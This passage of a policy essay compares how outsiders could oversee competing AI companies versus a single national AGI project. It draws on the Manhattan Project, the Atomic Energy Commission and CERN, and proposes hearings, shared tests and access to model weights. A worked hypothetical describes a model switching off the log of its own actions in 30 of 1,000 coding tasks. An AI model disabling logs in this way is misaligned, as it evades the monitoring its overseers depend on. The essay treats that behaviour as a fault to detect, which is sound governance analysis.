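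Anyone can request records from a federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act, which doesn't apply to private companies, but agencies can refuse to release classified records. Aschenbrenner expects the project to be a joint venture with companies, with a relationship to the Defense Department like that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Many of its files might then belong to contractors and fall outside the Act.

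The government could also stop a central project with a single order. One of Davidson and Hadshar's readers pointed out that fewer people would have to agree to a pause, but thought a government could also pause several companies if it regulated them heavily enough. Outsiders would still have to persuade someone to give the order. Davidson and Hadshar note that if a government centralised development to beat China, it might find a pause politically harder.

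### One bad result in both systems

Suppose a common test gives a model 1,000 coding jobs, each with a chance to switch off the log of its actions. The standard allows a model to do this once, and a new model does it 30 times.

In the first version of this story, the model belongs to one of five competing companies, and the other four companies' models each switch off the log at most once. In the second version, a national project replaces all five companies. The table shows what could happen if each system worked reasonably well.

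| | Five companies | One national project |
|---|---|---|
| Do outsiders get information? | A testing institute publishes all five scores | The public gets a redacted report |
| Can they ask questions? | Journalists ask the company to explain | A congressional committee demands an explanation |
| Can they pass judgement? | They can compare the score with the limit and four rivals | They can compare it with the limit and older models |
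| Can consequences follow? | Customers switch, or a regulator blocks the model | One order halts all frontier work |

Both systems can fail at every stage. If the company uses the model only internally, the institute may never test it. The national project might classify the score, and an engineer who gave it to a newspaper could go to prison, while an engineer at a private company who did the same would more likely be fired or sued.

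A company could refuse to answer journalists. The director of a central project would probably have to answer a committee, but its members might hear the answer in a closed session and be unable to repeat it. They would also need enough expertise to recognise a misleading answer.

The company can't plausibly call its result unavoidable when four rivals have done so much better. The director of the national project could make that claim, and few outsiders would know enough to disagree. The government could also decide that 30 was acceptable and change the limit.

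The weak record of documented responses to outside findings suggests that the company might carry on. The national project might too, if the officials who could stop it had promised the country that it would succeed. A hospital that no longer trusted the project's model would then have no other supplier.

Oversight of competing companies is most likely to fail at the last stage, when people know about a fault but can't make anyone fix it, while oversight of a national project is most likely to fail at the first, because secrecy keeps people from learning about the fault. Legislators can address the problem with companies by giving a regulator more power, as the EU has done. Secrecy is harder to overcome from outside, because voters can't demand action on results they don't know about.

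### Common tests with only one developer

Common tests lose much of their value when there is only one developer to test. With several developers, the best score shows what is possible. With two, outsiders can see a difference, but it's harder to tell which result is unusual. With one, they can only compare the latest model with a fixed limit, an older model or a foreign one. A national project that reduced its result from 40 switched-off logs to 30 would seem to be making progress, even if another method would have reduced it to one.

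Common procedures would still help outsiders to compare testers. If American and British institutes ran the same 1,000 jobs on the same model and counted 30 and 34 failures, the American government would find the result hard to dismiss. If they counted 30 and 3, the institutes would need to find out why. But the British institute could run the tests only if the American government gave it access to the model.

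Under a central project, the government could classify the tests as well as the scores. Today an academic who distrusts an official test can write another and run it on a released product. If the government classified the methods and released no product, outsiders could not run their own tests or argue about the quality of the official one.

Under a central project, the government would also be evaluating its own models. An honest institute might find every fault, but its director and the project's director could report to the same president. The United States has tried a similar arrangement.

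### The nuclear record

The Manhattan Project shows that formal powers may achieve little without information. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the reporter Catie Edmondson explains that Congress approved $800 million for the atomic bomb in 1944 under the heading "expediting production". Only seven or eight members of the 531-seat Congress knew what the money was for. According to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*, congressional leaders told other members that such spending was part of the war effort and could not be questioned.

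Some members of Congress asked about the project anyway. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, described the problem in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945). The project had cost $1.2 billion and employed about 120,000 people, and members were growing impatient because they could learn nothing official about it. The War Department had already refused to let a Senate committee under Harry Truman visit a site in Washington State.

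Albert Engel, a congressman on the subcommittee responsible for the army's budget, threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he expected to satisfy the congressman "for the time being". Engel could vote against the money, but knew too little to decide whether he should. He eventually visited one of the sites, but only with the president's approval.

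The atomic bomb project's secrecy was far from perfect. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* reports that number of leak investigations. It also says the project set the pattern for later secret programmes, including hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress.

After the Second World War, Congress gave control of nuclear technology to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official history, explains that a 1954 law made the AEC responsible for making weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its dangers. These responsibilities proved incompatible. The AEC put its military and promotional work first, which gradually damaged its credibility on safety. Early on, it approved an experimental reactor on Lake Erie despite its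 own expert advisers' reservations.

*Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a chapter written while the AEC still existed, describes how the agency responded when its tests went badly. In small-scale tests in Idaho in late 1970, emergency water escaped through the broken pipe instead of cooling the model reactor, which cast doubt on the computer models behind reactors' emergency cooling systems. In June 1971 the AEC adopted interim safety criteria that every reactor already operating or awaiting a licence could meet.

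That same month, the AEC cancelled funding for other experiments, in which fuel rods had ruptured at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the maximum its criteria allowed. These results cast doubt on the criteria, which no existing reactor would fail.

Outsiders could challenge the AEC because the law let them ask for a public hearing before the agency licensed a reactor. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did so in 1971. Its members knew little about reactor engineering, but they understood the physics well enough to find false assumptions in the AEC's calculations. At national hearings the next year, they were surprised by how many of the AEC's own experts shared their doubts.

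By 1974, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should promote it and regulate it. On 11 October 1974, President Gerald Ford signed the law that split the Atomic Energy Commission (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*), 20 years after Congress had created the conflict of interest by giving the commission both jobs.

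The AEC's history gives some support to both sides. Outsiders helped reform a powerful state body even though it had no rival. But they needed a legal right to a hearing, and the hearings concerned privately owned civilian power stations. A government might treat a national AGI project more like nuclear weapons.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, warns that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and there is good reason to treat these cases carefully. The Manhattan Project took place during a world war, when the government censored the press. It also had no product that the public could try, whereas millions of people have used frontier models and would notice if companies stopped releasing them. The two cases show that secrecy and self-regulation can defeat formal oversight, but not how often this would happen.

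### CERN's council

CERN itself is a more encouraging example of a central project. Its governing council gives each member state one vote, approves the budget and appoints the director-general. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available.

CERN also shows that a central project can contain rivals. Its Large Hadron Collider has two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS. Separate teams run them, so each can check the other's discoveries. An AGI project could have two teams build or test models independently, but they would share an employer and might both hesitate to embarrass it.

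The council still represents governments rather than the public directly. Those governments lose little by being open, because particle physics has few immediate military or commercial uses. They might vote very differently about a technology that could give them a military advantage.

### Letting outsiders test a central project

Davidson and Hadshar suggest a compromise in which a central project does only the safety testing and initial training of models. Several companies then adapt the models and sell them. The project couldn't sell services or lobby politicians.

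This would restore some of the comparisons that outsiders need. If every company's product switched off its log, the shared model would probably be at fault, but if only one did, that company's own changes would be the more likely cause. The companies would also have the expertise and fairly deep access needed to find faults in the central project's work. But because they would depend on the project for the shared model, the most important part of their products, they might be as reluctant to criticise it as evaluators are to criticise developers. A legal right to continued supply would reduce that reluctance.

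Another option is to keep the competing companies and centralise only the decision to train a much more capable model. Davidson and Hadshar mention a central body whose approval developers would need first. One reader proposed that every project send standardised results to an umbrella organisation. These ideas would work well together, because the central body could compare the projects and stop a dangerous one without owning any of them. The public would benefit much more if the body also had to publish the results.

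Outsiders could also study slightly older models. To stop a leading developer from getting too far ahead, Davidson and Hadshar suggest making it sell other projects the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one. If universities and testing institutes got these weights too, they could examine the models' inner workings and warn about faults that the newest model might share. The main drawback is that more copies would give thieves more chances to steal the weights.

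If a government built its own AGI, the AEC's history suggests that the testers should belong to a separate agency from the start and that outsiders should have a right to a hearing. Before each major training run, for example, the project could publish a notice and give outside groups 30 days to object. Experts with security clearances could question the project's staff on the groups' behalf, and a panel would publish its decision and as much of its reasoning as possible. Small groups would need money to take part, since the AEC's hearings sometimes lasted for months. A government that thought it was in a race would be tempted to skip the hearing, so the law would have to forbid training to begin without one.

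### Evidence that would favour either side

The case for several companies would be stronger if rivals regularly exposed serious faults in each other's models, or if companies with poor scores lost customers. It would also be stronger if companies documented many more repairs once the new European and American laws had been in force for a few years. If companies still ignored bad results under binding laws, the case for a central project would look better.

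Supporters of a central project could also point to a government that published a damaging test of its own most important AI system and delayed the system because of it. So far, most of their case rests on what a government would have the power to do.

If the US government bought shares in AI companies, outsiders could get early evidence of whether ownership affects its evaluations by comparing CAISI's reports on those companies' models with AISI's reports on the same models. If CAISI's reports became noticeably rarer or milder, people would have good reason to doubt that a government could impartially evaluate a project it owned outright.
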